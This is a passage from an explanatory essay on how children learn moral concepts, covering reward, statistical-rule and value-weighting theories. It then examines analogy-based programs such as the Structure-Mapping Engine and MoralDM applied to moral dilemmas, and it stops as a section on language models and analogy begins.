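Other theories hold that people learn morality mainly from good and bad experiences. Kaj Sotala's reward-based account of values is one example. The psychologist Fiery Cushman's more detailed version distinguishes two ways of learning from reward. A person can learn to value an outcome and then work out which action leads to it, or she can attach the value directly to the action, as when a child who has burned her hand dislikes reaching for the stove. On this view, children start with pleasure, pain and some distress at other people's distress. They learn from the consequences of their actions, including punishment, and come to dislike certain kinds of act as well as care about results.

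This would explain why harming someone with one's own hands feels worse than letting the same harm happen. In an experiment by Cushman and colleagues, volunteers showed physical signs of stress when they imitated violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. But the volunteers were adults, and the experiment could not show where their aversion came from.

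Reward alone seems a poor way to learn a rule like "respect your elders". The philosopher Shaun Nichols points out that parents can tell a child the rule, and that it would be cruel to train her by reward and punishment instead. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, accepts this but thinks children need to be told rules and also to be rewarded and punished. Parents say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions. A child may learn that white lies are an exception partly because nobody punishes her for telling them, and partly because she isn't much hurt when someone tells her one.

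The philosopher Peter Railton takes a broader view of learning from experience. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he says that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes, other minds and what would have happened otherwise, because all of these belong to one body of general understanding. Piaget's cups fit this well, since a child who can't yet work out what the boy intended can hardly blame him for it. But many abilities improve between the ages of three and eight, so the fact that two improve together is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

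### Inferring rules from examples

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that ordinary statistical reasoning can explain distinctions that Mikhail considers innate. A child starts with a set of possible rules, hears adults call certain acts violations, and comes to believe the rule that makes those examples most likely. The argument relies on the size principle, under which the narrowest rule that fits the examples gains the most support.

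Suppose a narrow rule forbids 10 kinds of act, and a broad rule forbids those 10 and 10 more. A child hears her parents object to five acts, all of which both rules forbid. If each objection is a random pick from everything the rule forbids, any particular pick has a chance of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 20 under the broad one. For five picks the chances are:

- narrow rule: (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000
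- broad rule: (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3,200,000

The five examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1. A child who began with no preference should now be about 97% sure of it. This makes intuitive sense, because if the broad rule applied, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody mentioned the other ten kinds.

The result depends on what the child believed beforehand and on how the examples reach her. If she first thought the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one, the same examples would leave the narrow rule ahead by only 3.2 to 1, and a single example from outside the first ten kinds of act would rule out the narrow rule. If her parents react to whatever happens in front of them, and the other ten kinds of act never come up at home, she would expect the same five rebukes under either rule, so the examples favour neither.

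Nichols applies the principle to the difference between doing something and allowing it. A rule against breaking promises covers only one's own conduct, while a rule to minimise broken promises also covers failing to stop other people from breaking theirs. Children mostly hear objections to what somebody did, so they should infer the narrower rule. According to May, Nichols's *Rational rules* (2021) treats the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it in the same way. The book also offers an explanation of Turiel's distinction. A child who finds that everyone condemns stealing will take the rule to hold everywhere, but if people disagree about marrying cousins, she may conclude that the answer depends on where one lives.

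But the size principle can't be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that from a single violation, people inferred a rule against doing something, not a rule against allowing it. With one example, the size principle favors a rule half the size by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned that most rules are about what one does, and so expect the next rule to be the same. An innate expectation would produce the same result, and the two are hard to tell apart in adults, who have had decades to develop either.

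Partington and colleagues tested the principle more directly. They told 480 adults about an island of roughly 100 inhabitants from two imaginary peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore, say, a ribbon. The participants watched a video that described four ribbon-wearers from one group as each breaking a rule, then decided whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking it. If the four offenders come from a small minority, the size principle strongly favours a rule that applies only to that minority, whereas a rule for everyone remains fairly plausible if they come from the majority.

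| Offenders' share of the island | Chance of a rule for everyone, by the size principle | Adults who applied the rule to the other people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction but far less than predicted. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone, but no single strength of bias fits all the figures. If the share of adults is taken as the probability that the average adult gave the inclusive rule, that adult must have favoured the rule beforehand by about 240 to 1 in the first row but only about 2 to 1 in the last. People evidently notice how large the group is, but they don't appear to do this calculation.

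In a second study, with 120 children, those aged seven and eight behaved much like adults. They confined the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of usable trials when that group was a minority and in 18% when it was the majority. Children aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone in both cases, although how they stated the rule varied somewhat with group size. The younger children's behavior is hard to reconcile with the size principle as an account of early learning, since children that age have had moral rules for years, and equally hard to reconcile with the view that children are born tribal and assume that any rule applies to only one group.

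Nichols concedes that his theory does not explain how children acquire concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong. A child who lacked them could not frame the rules she is supposed to choose between. Nativists add that showing how children could learn a rule statistically does not show that they do. May notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, forgotten birthdays and unwashed dishes, so a good theory has to explain how people learn broad rules as well as narrow ones.

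### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, start from a different problem. A child has to learn how much weight to give to her brother, to a classmate and to a stranger when their interests conflict. They describe a person's values with a formula:

U = (1 − γ) × R(self) + γ × (α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …)

R is someone's welfare in a given outcome, as a single number. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the person deciding cares about others relative to herself. Each α (alpha) is the weight she gives to one other person, and U is the total she tries to maximize.

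Nobody could learn a separate α for every person she will ever meet, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build it from general relationships:

α = φ + w(kin) + w(group) + w(all people) + …

Each w is the weight she gives to a relationship, and it counts only if that relationship holds. The full list also includes people who return her favours and members of a wider cooperative community. φ (phi) stands for any special feeling about the person not covered by these relationships.

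For example, an aunt might have a γ of 0.5, with weights of 0.3 for kin, 0.1 for her group and 0.1 for all people. Her nephew belongs to all three categories, so his α is 0.5. A foreigner she has never met belongs only to the last, so the foreigner's α is 0.1. She can give up 10 units of her own welfare to give someone else 30. Doing nothing gives U = 0. Helping the nephew gives U = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5, which is better than doing nothing. Helping the foreigner gives U = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = −3.5, which is worse.

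People do not always choose the option with the highest total. In the model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's total and a larger β (beta) means more consistent choices. With β set at 1, the aunt helps her nephew about 92% of the time and the foreigner about 3%.

A child watching the aunt can't see her weights, so she has to infer them from the aunt's choices. Suppose the child considers two possibilities, that the aunt has the family-minded weights above or that she is impartial, with 0.5 for all people and nothing extra for kin or group. The child learns little from seeing the aunt help the nephew, because an impartial aunt would also do that 92% of the time. But if the aunt refuses to help the foreigner, the evidence favours the family-minded weights by about 13 to 1, because a family-minded aunt would refuse 97% of the time and an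 impartial one 8%. The full model considers every combination of weights and assumes that members of a group have similar ones, so the child can also use what she learns about her aunt to infer something about neighbours she hardly knows.

A child can know someone's values without adopting them, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways in which she sets her own weights. She can move them towards the weights of people she values, usually starting with a parent. If the parent cares about the group, the child comes to value its members too and then adopts some of their values. She can also reduce conflict between her weights and her feelings. For example, a father who disapproves of homosexuality may discover that his own child is gay. By his principles, he should now value the child less than he does, and he can remove the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. This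 part of the model draws on Campbell and Kumar's account of moral consistency reasoning. May thinks that this kind of reasoning helped change American attitudes to gay people, and that Nichols's theory leaves it out.

The model has so far been tested only in simulations. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, a learner who watched between 500 and 2,000 choices soon worked out the weights of her relatives and her own group, but remained unsure about the other group. In other simulations, everyone at first cared mainly about their relatives and their own group. Impartial weights dominated after three generations if a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, and after about ten if people became attached mostly to those they already met often. Almost nothing changed without the mechanism that reduces inner conflict.

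These results follow from the model's assumptions, and whether children learn this way remains to be tested. One test would be whether children who befriend an unremarkable member of another group come to care more about other outsiders. If they don't, that would count against the model. Even if it passed, the model would explain only part of morality. Its learner already has the categories of kin, group and person, and learns how much weight to give each. She could learn how much a stranger's loss matters without learning what stealing is. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out giving people what they deserve for merit or effort.

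### How the mind stores a moral concept

None of these theories fully explains what a child has in her head once she has learned a concept such as theft. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates objects to defining justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, because it would not be just to return borrowed weapons to a friend who had gone mad. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, an essay he first wrote some twenty years earlier, notes that philosophers still test definitions this way. They assume that people unconsciously know a set of conditions that every case of justice meets and nothing else does.

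Experiments on everyday concepts have cast doubt on the assumption that the mind applies a concept by checking conditions. Among apples, lemons, coconuts and olives, people rate apples as the most typical fruit, followed by the others in that order. They also recognise typical fruits faster, though checking conditions would not obviously take longer for an olive than for an apple. Psychologists have suggested instead that people store a prototype, which is a list of features common among members of the kind, or that they remember particular examples, such as a childhood spaniel for the concept dog. A new thing belongs to the kind if it is similar enough to the prototype or the remembered examples.

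The philosopher Paul Churchland extended the prototype view to morality. He argued that moral knowledge is more like a skill than a set of rules, and that the brain acquires it as an artificial neural network does, by adjusting gradually over many examples. After training, cases of theft produce similar patterns of activity in the network, with the pattern for a typical theft near the middle of the group. On this view, people who disagree about a hard case may be placing it near different prototypes, and they argue largely by trying to get each other to see it as closer to one than to another. Churchland's view resembles Sotala's definition of a concept as a region in a space, and it makes human and machine learning look alike from the start.

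Each format gives analogy a different part to play, as the pupil who copies a classmate's idea shows.

| What the child has stored | How she judges the copied idea | What analogy could do |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of theft | She checks each condition, and says no if one of them is that the owner loses the thing | Help her to find the conditions or revise them |
| A prototype of theft | She counts the typical features that it has, such as secrecy and a missing permission | Little, unless the features include relations between people |
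| Remembered thefts | She compares it with cases such as the stolen toy | Supply the judgment directly, if she compares relations |

Remembered examples suit analogy best because they preserve the cases an analogy draws on. But learning from examples need not involve analogy, since psychologists usually measure similarity to examples by counting shared features, which may be superficial. Stich observes that moral teachers prefer parables and fables to definitions, perhaps because people store moral knowledge as examples and stories. However, children often remember a story well and still miss its moral, so remembering it may not help them much.

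When Stich wrote the essay, he knew of no experiments on how people store moral concepts. He reported that even for fruit and birds, neither prototypes nor examples seemed to be enough, and that concepts probably also include something more like a theory. Different moral concepts could also be stored in different ways. A prototype of cruelty is easy to imagine, but wrong acts are so varied that a prototype of them would have few features. Stich also discussed a fourth possibility, a system of interlocking rules like the one Mikhail proposes. He pointed out that moral judgment might be as much like a doctor's diagnosis, or knowing what to expect in a restaurant, as like grammar.

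### How far the accounts agree

Researchers in these traditions agree on more than their arguments suggest. By about age four, children make moral judgments that go beyond anything adults have told them, usually after little explicit teaching. What they learn depends partly on the society around them. Everyone in this debate also thinks that children start with something. Even Nichols and his colleagues assume that a child begins with concepts and a way of weighing evidence, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow that the tendency to give some weight to other people's welfare may be innate.

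Researchers disagree mainly about where the preference for certain rules comes from. Mikhail attributes the distinction between intended and foreseen harm to inborn principles, while Nichols attributes it to statistical learning. Adults' judgments of the fire alarm case can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare children who had grown up hearing different kinds of rebuke, but that is hard to arrange. The size principle, which makes narrow rules the default, also conflicts directly with the finding that five-year-olds applied a new rule to everyone.

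Each theory may describe part of moral learning. A child could learn the rule "don't hit" from her parents, come to dislike hitting by seeing others cry, work out the rule's scope from examples, and learn to defend it through years of argument. Researchers have also found that adults and children sometimes judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it, which none of these theories describes. A theory that combined all these processes would be plausible, but it would fit almost any result unless it specified when each process takes over.

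No existing theory predicts the course of a particular child's learning. Kohlberg's comes closest, because he predicted an order of stages and then followed the same people for years, but he predicted the kinds of reasons they would give, not when they would acquire any concept. Partington and colleagues predicted how groups of children would respond to an invented rule a few minutes after encountering it. An adequate theory would predict which acts a child would call stealing at four from a record of what she had heard, seen and suffered by the age of three. Researchers have recorded many conversations between parents and children, so a partial test of such predictions seems feasible.

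Analogy is seldom central to these theories. For Piaget and Kohlberg, it could help a child take another person's point of view, but it does not drive the stages. A follower of Turiel could say that children compare harmful episodes to find what they share. Analogy has little role in Mikhail's theory, because inborn principles already determine which features of an act matter. Someone who learns from reward must treat a new situation as like an old one, although surface similarity would often be enough. Nichols's learner must recognise that two acts are of the same kind before she can count them as examples of one rule, and she might do this by analogy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues name analogy as one source of the feelings that make people revise their weights, but in their simulations they set those feelings by hand and don't model the analogies.

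### Comparing machines with an unsettled standard

Machines may learn morality differently from people, but there is no agreed account of how people learn it, so the difference depends on which theory is right. For example, a program might receive thousands of labelled violations and infer how far each rule extends. If Nichols is right, the program is doing much of what a child does. If Mikhail is right, it lacks the principles that children are born with, although an engineer could try to build them in. If Cushman is right, it lacks rewards and discomfort, and a program that learned from reward would be closer to a child.

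Some differences between how children and language models learn do not depend on the choice of theory. Children learn among particular people they love and sometimes annoy, and they hear far fewer words than a language model reads. But a critic who argues that these differences matter has to explain what they contribute to a moral concept, and that requires a theory. Anyone who claims that machines do learn as people do needs one too.

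Machines might also help decide between the theories. May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this would be evidence against Nichols's theory. Success would be less informative, because it would show that statistical learning is sufficient for the task, not that children use it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect that a machine with too little initial structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much could not represent the variety of moral views that people hold.

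Until one theory does better than the others, specific findings about children are more useful than whole theories as standards for judging machines. Five-year-olds mostly apply a new rule to everyone, even when all the known offenders belong to a small minority, while children of seven or eight more often apply it only to that minority. A machine that started with narrow rules and gradually widened them would differ measurably from children, whichever theory is correct.

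## How did programs built for analogy handle moral cases?

A programmer who wants a computer to pair up two situations has to specify every step, while a psychologist's account of how people do it can be somewhat vague. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and colleagues, including Gentner, have written analogy programs since the 1980s, and Forbus's group has tried some of them on moral dilemmas since 2008. These programs store information as explicit statements, so researchers can see how they handle a moral case much more easily than they can see how a child does.

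### The Structure-Mapping Engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) turned Gentner's theory into a program that matches two cases and carries conclusions from one to the other. Other programs must recall the source case and keep the shared pattern. The program takes each case as a list of statements. TAKES(boy, truck) means that the boy takes the truck. A statement can also relate other statements, so CAUSES(TAKES(boy, truck), LACKS(girl, truck)) means that the taking leaves the girl without the truck. The program has no definition of taking and only checks whether the same label appears in both lists.

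Suppose a programmer encodes the stolen toy and the copied idea like this:

| Relation | Toy case | Idea case |
|---|---|---|
| HAD-FIRST | girl, truck | classmate, idea |
| USES | boy, truck | pupil, idea |
| TAKES | boy, truck | pupil, idea; also pupil, credit |
| DID-NOT-ASK | boy, girl | pupil, classmate |
| LACKS | girl, truck | classmate, credit |
| CAUSES | taking the truck, lacking it | taking the credit, lacking it |
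| JUSTIFIES | lacking the truck, making the boy return it | no statement |

The current version of the program then goes through five steps (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017, *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*).

1. Propose. It matches every statement in one list with every statement in the other that has the same relation, whether or not the matches fit together. Here it finds seven, because taking the truck matches both taking the idea and taking the credit.
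2. Discard. Matching two statements also pairs the things in them. HAD-FIRST pairs the truck with the idea, while LACKS pairs it with the credit. Each thing may have only one counterpart, so these two matches cannot belong to the same analogy. The parts of a statement must match too, so the CAUSES match depends on pairing the truck with the credit.
3. Score. Each match receives some support of its own and passes some down to the matches inside it.
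4. Merge. Starting with the best-scoring group of connected matches, the program adds every other group that is compatible with it. This produces one whole mapping, or sometimes a few.
5. Project. If a statement in the source has no counterpart but is connected to statements that do, the program fills in the missing part of the target.

A simple version of the scoring gives each matched relation one point, plus another if it sits inside a larger matched statement. If the truck corresponds to the idea, four relations match (HAD-FIRST, USES, TAKES and DID-NOT-ASK), for a score of 4. If it corresponds to the credit, four relations also match (CAUSES, TAKES, LACKS and DID-NOT-ASK), but TAKES and LACKS each get an extra point for being part of CAUSES, for a score of 6. The credit scores higher because the taking then explains the loss. By default, the program also drops any mapping that scores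 more than 20% below the best one, so on this scoring it would drop the mapping to the idea.

The projection comes from the last row of the table. The girl's lack of the truck justifies making the boy return it, and her lack of the truck corresponds to the classmate's lack of credit. So the program infers that the classmate's lack of credit justifies making the pupil return the credit. That conclusion is sensible, but the program can't determine whether it is. Falkenhainer and colleagues rely on a later stage to check each inference against other knowledge and decide whether it is useful.

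If the programmer had never mentioned credit, the truck could correspond only to the idea. The program would then infer that taking the idea leaves the classmate without it, which is false. A child who noticed something wrong with that inference might then think of credit. The Structure-Mapping Engine can't do that, because it can't add anything to the description it receives.

The program handles surface similarity as the theory predicts. In one of the original examples, water flows from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher, and heat flows from hot coffee to an ice cube because the coffee is warmer. The program tries pairing the water with the coffee, since both are liquids, but gives a higher score to pairing the water with the heat. Nothing in the program is specific to physics, so it should work just as well on a case of theft, provided somebody has written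 out the relations.

### MoralDM

*MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that predicts how most people will answer a moral dilemma. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People in a psychology experiment tended not to redirect the convoy. Psychologists explain such answers by protected values, which are things, such as human life, that people refuse to trade for a greater benefit. Protected values concern acts more than outcomes, so someone who holds one objects to causing 100 deaths even if doing nothing leaves 1,000 people dead.

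MoralDM combines rules about protected values with comparison to solved cases. It first checks the dilemma for a protected value. If there isn't one, the rules choose the option with the best total outcome. If there is, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers. It treats two quantities A and B as close when

|A − B| ≤ k × (the larger of |A| and |B|)

where k is between 0 and 1, and a protected value raises it. To take 1,000 deaths and 100 deaths, the difference is 900 and the larger number is 1,000, so they count as close once k reaches 0.9. (The published example compares totals of 900 and −900, which this formula would never treat as close, so the program presumably does something slightly different.) When the outcomes are close and a protected value is involved, the rules pick the option that does not violate it. In the convoy dilemma, that means doing nothing.

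Meanwhile, the Structure-Mapping Engine compares the dilemma with every solved case in memory. A solved case counts as a vote if it is similar enough and the gap between its outcomes is small or large, as in the dilemma. The convoy dilemma matches a case about a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year in one area and could save 200 in another. The solution there was to leave the money where it was, so this case counts as a vote for leaving the convoy where it is. The option with the most votes wins. If the rules and the analogies give different answers, MoralDM uses the answer from the rules.

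Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the majority of people in the original experiment. They tested the program on two published sets of scenarios, and for each scenario it could consult the solutions to all the others in the set.

| Scenarios | MoralDM | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 about harming one person to save several | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 about trade-offs such as the convoy | 11 | 8 | 11 |

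MoralDM matched people on 15 of 16 scenarios. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) reports the same result for the 12 trade-offs, and a match on all 8 scenarios in a selection from the two sets.

One of the trade-offs involved Israeli settlements. The rules gave no answer, because nobody had told the program that Israelis might regard land as sacred. The program still reached the majority's answer by analogy, because the scenario resembled others, such as one about saving a nature preserve. Comparison with solved cases made up for the missing rule, as an advocate of learning by analogy would hope.

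MoralDM's score of 11 out of 12 is less impressive than it looks. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) excluded most of the available dilemmas because the right answer was always to do nothing, so a program could do well by chance. If doing nothing was also always the right answer in these trade-offs, as seems likely, a program that always recommended it would have scored at least as well as MoralDM.

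Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether the analogy part improved with experience by running it on eight dilemmas with libraries of one to seven solved cases. With more cases, it gave more right answers and less often failed to answer. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

MoralDM also has two obvious gaps as a model of human learning. It compares each new dilemma with every case it has solved, while people recall only a few. And it keeps those cases separate, so it never extracts the pattern they share, no matter how many it solves.

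### Recalling and keeping cases

Blass and Forbus filled both gaps by adding two existing programs, one to recall cases and one to store them. They used dilemmas that are easy to confuse. In one, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one. Most people find this acceptable. In another, someone could save the nine by throwing a guest onto the bomb, which most people find unacceptable. The usual explanation is the principle of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of preventing a greater harm but forbids using them as the means. The two stories are so alike that a learner who heard one would first recall the other, which would suggest the wrong answer.

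The recall program works in two stages. The first reduces each case to a list of how often each kind of statement occurs, then scores a pair of cases by multiplying the matching entries of their lists and adding the results. If one case contains TAKES twice and LACKS once, and another contains TAKES once and LACKS three times, their score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. This is quick but crude. It ignores how the statements fit together, so a story in which the boy takes the girl's truck gets the same score as one in which she takes his. Up to three of the best cases go on to the second stage, where the Structure-Mapping Engine takes account of how the statements fit together. The design follows the finding that people recall stories by surface similarity but prefer to reason from stories with matching relations.

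One program merges similar cases into a generalisation. It replaces the particular people and objects with placeholders and records how often each fact occurred. If the cases were a stolen truck, a stolen bicycle and a stolen coat, the fact that the owner had not given permission would have a probability of 1. If only one owner cried, that fact would have a probability of 1/3. When the program compares a new case with the generalisation, it ignores facts below a certain probability. A detail found in only one case becomes less probable as more cases are added, so the program eventually ignores it.

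Blass and Forbus tested eight dilemmas, made up of four confusable pairs like the two about the bomb. For each dilemma, they gave the program every possible selection of solved cases from the other seven. That makes 127 libraries per dilemma, from a single case up to all seven. They compared four versions of the program:

| What the program compared the dilemma with | With 5 to 7 solved cases | With all 7 |
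|---|---|---|
| Generalisations it recalled | Joint best | All correct |
| Every solved case, one by one | Joint best | All correct |
| A mixture of generalisations and cases it recalled | Significantly worse | All correct |
| Single cases it recalled | Significantly worse | Not all correct |

With four cases or fewer, the three versions that used recall did about equally well. With larger libraries, the version that used only generalisations did better than the other two. It did exactly as well as comparing the dilemma with every case, with much less computation, and confusing cases in the library did not significantly harm its performance. On the same dilemmas, the analogy part of the original MoralDM never got more than 75% right without the rules. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary, since eight dilemmas about one principle cover very little of morality.

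Each of the four versions either answered correctly or gave no answer. Before accepting a precedent, the program checked whether anything carried over from it would contradict a known fact about the new dilemma. If so, the program tried another precedent, and if it ran out of precedents, it gave no answer. A child has no such check against misleading comparisons. Accuracy here therefore means the share of dilemmas that the program answered.

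The known facts also contained much of the moral analysis. Before any comparison took place, rules written by the researchers determined whether an option violated a protected value, how many people it affected and whether it was an act or an omission. They also determined whether it prevented another harm and, if so, whether the person harmed was the means of preventing it. Each solved case came with a statement listing these facts as the reasons for the right choice. Blass and Forbus correctly observe that the program followed the principle of double effect without anyone stating it. However, the program did not have to learn that using someone as a means matters, because the researchers' rules supplied that distinction in every case.

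Even so, this program came the closest of any of these to acquiring a moral concept by analogy. It compared cases, kept what they shared, and used the result to judge a dilemma it had not seen, but it learned only how to combine moral notions it already had. Blass and Forbus hoped that a later version would learn the notions themselves from cases, and would read stories such as Aesop's fables instead of psychologists' dilemmas.

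### Advice, networks and instruction

Bruce McLaren's Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth, and lists their morally relevant similarities and differences. His SIROCCO takes a case in engineering ethics and finds earlier cases and sections of a professional code that seem relevant to it. As Dehghani and colleagues point out, both programs offer considerations and arguments to a human user, who makes the decision. This aim is modest and probably sensible, since a poor precedent does little damage if an engineer can read it and set it aside. It also means that the programs depend on their users' understanding of the moral concepts.

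In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini took nearly the opposite approach, using a small neural network and no list of reasons. He trained it on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and then tested it on new ones. He wanted to examine the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people can learn to judge cases without using moral principles, much as a network does. Guarini concluded that it may well be possible to sort some cases without consulting any principle. But people also reclassify cases when they notice an inconsistency, as Campbell and Kumar describe, and Guarini argued that principles explain this better. His network judged one case at a time, so it could not compare two cases to find a reason for judging them differently.

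People also learn by being told, and *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presents a program that learns this way. Olson and Forbus taught it with 100 sentences. Half were instructions, such as "You should not eat in the bathroom", and half were reports of what people do, such as "People often sing at recitals". The program stores what people should do separately from what they do, so it can record both that stealing is forbidden and that people sometimes steal.

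When its teachers disagree, the program combines their instructions by weight. It assigns 0.9 of each instruction's weight to the verdict given and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, since no teacher is entirely reliable. Suppose that a driver and a sign both permit eating on the bus, two friends say you must not, and a stranger says you should. The program multiplies the weights together, throws out the combinations that contradict one another, and rescales what is left. Its resulting belief is about 0.48 that eating on the bus is optional, 0.48 that it is forbidden and 0.04 that it is obligatory. If only the two friends had spoken, its belief that eating is forbidden would have been 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

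After its lessons, the program answered all 94 test questions correctly, but the answers were already in the sentences it had been taught. Having been told "You should not steal", it answered that stealing is impermissible. Its concept of stealing came from a large store of knowledge that other people had built, and it had no way to decide whether copying an idea counts as stealing. The method involves no analogy, since it has no source case to match with a new one. The program shows that a machine can learn moral rules by instruction, as children do to some extent, and that it can do so with very little grasp of the concepts in those rules.

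The program would just as readily have learned that stealing is fine. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that any system that learns its norms entirely from data, including his own, is right about morality only if it happens to have good teachers. He proposes a test based on Turiel's questions about pyjamas and hitting. Researchers would teach a system ordinary norms, then the reverse. The system should give up its conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but still classify hitting people with a bat as wrong. Olson thinks a system would need some built-in moral principles to pass. He takes seriously the objection that this only gives more authority to whoever builds them in, but answers that the principles should be so abstract that they depend less on any one society's outlook.

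### The hand-encoding objection

In 1992 the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had already done the hard part before the Structure-Mapping Engine ran. Somebody has to reduce a real situation to a short list of relations, deciding what to include and how to describe it. If that person encodes two cases using exactly the relations they share, the program has little left to discover, because the intelligent work was done in the encoding.

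In the example of the toy and the idea, the program matched the truck with the credit because the programmer had written that the pupil *takes* the credit and that the classmate *lacks* it. But most of what the child had to learn was that a person can take credit, and that this leaves someone else without it. This is easy to miss because "taking credit" is an ordinary English phrase. If the programmer had written instead that the audience admires the pupil and does not admire the classmate, the program would have found no loss in the idea case to match the loss of the truck.

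The program can treat two descriptions differently even when they are logically equivalent. Falkenhainer and colleagues give the example of a red block, which can be recorded either as RED(block) or as a statement that the block's colour equals red. Relations normally have to be identical to match, so the program would not pair STEALS in one case with TAKES-WITHOUT-ASKING in another, although newer versions can relax this requirement.

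Forbus's group took the objection seriously when it built MoralDM. Dehghani and colleagues worried about "tailorability", the risk that researchers would choose a description because it makes a particular example come out right. They therefore used a language program that other projects also used, and a general store of 1.2 million facts about everyday things. But people still rewrote each dilemma in simple English and chose among the interpretations that the language program offered. The rewritten convoy dilemma contains the sentence "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp", which makes the causal link explicit. Dehghani and colleagues encoded 8 of the 12 trade-offs by hand. Blass and Forbus had to add facts to their own cases, such as that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus.

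Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed an alternative called Copycat, a program that builds its description of a problem while it looks for the analogy. It works on puzzles about strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because the last letter has moved on by one. If the string is *iijjkk*, most say *iijjll*, which requires treating each pair of letters as a single unit. Copycat starts with only the individual letters, without instructions to pair them, and runs many small routines in a partly random order. One might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, another might group them, and a third might tentatively match the group to the letter *c*. Each discovery makes related ideas more active, which changes what the routines are likely to look for next. Copycat can also break up a grouping that leads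 nowhere. This is much like a child who first matches the toy with the idea, finds that nothing is missing, and then looks for something that is.

However, Copycat's builders still supplied its concepts, giving it the alphabet and a network of ideas such as *successor*, *same* and *opposite*. The program can choose among these and combine them, but it cannot add a new one such as *credit*. Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues made a similar point in their 1998 reply. They argued that matching is a general process, which people apply to heat, atoms and politics, and that it makes sense to study it separately from how people perceive each subject. The two processes can still alternate, with a failed match prompting a new description. They thought a program that works only on letter strings is weak evidence about analogy in general.

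The reply is a reasonable defence of the Structure-Mapping Engine as a model of matching, which is all its authors had claimed it to be. It doesn't help much with learning moral concepts, where deciding what to notice is a large part of the problem. Forbus's group has since conceded some of the point, listing hand-coded descriptions among the limitations of most work on programs for analogy, including some of its own.

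A language model can turn the story of the pupil and the classmate, written in ordinary English, into a list of relations in seconds. If it encodes each story without seeing the other, neither the model nor the researcher can tailor one description to fit the other. That answers the worry about tailoring, as long as the researcher doesn't give the model a list of relations that already contains the solution. A smaller problem is that the model may describe the same relation in different words in the two stories, so that the Structure-Mapping Engine misses the match.

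The objection that the hard part happens before the matching still applies, but the language model now does that part instead of a person. If it writes that the pupil takes the credit, it has taken the important step before any structure mapping begins, perhaps because its training text is full of such complaints. Such a combined system could judge moral cases well and be much more practical than MoralDM. But it would be weak evidence that a machine can acquire a moral concept by analogy, unless one knew how the language model arrived at its relations.

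Such a system would also not be human-like throughout. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, distinguish programs that merely produce human-like answers from programs that produce them by the mechanisms psychologists attribute to people. They place language models in the first group, while the Structure-Mapping Engine directly enforces the constraints of Gentner's theory, such as giving each thing only one counterpart. This makes the engine more human-like only if Gentner's theory is right about people, and only in how it matches situations. Neither the theory nor the engine explains how people come to see a situation as a set of relations.

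## Can language models draw analogies as people do?

Language models read ordinary text, so researchers can give them the same puzzles and stories they give people, without first converting the material into lists of relations. They have done this since 2022 and have disagreed about the results from the start. Early disputes mostly concerned letter puzzles, which have no moral content but make it fairly easy to tell whether a solver has followed a relation or fallen back on something familiar. Stories are closer to the way people learn morality, but a correct answer about a story is harder to interpret. The results from before 2025 concern models that their makers have since replaced, but the questions they raised are still open.

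### A shuffled alphabet

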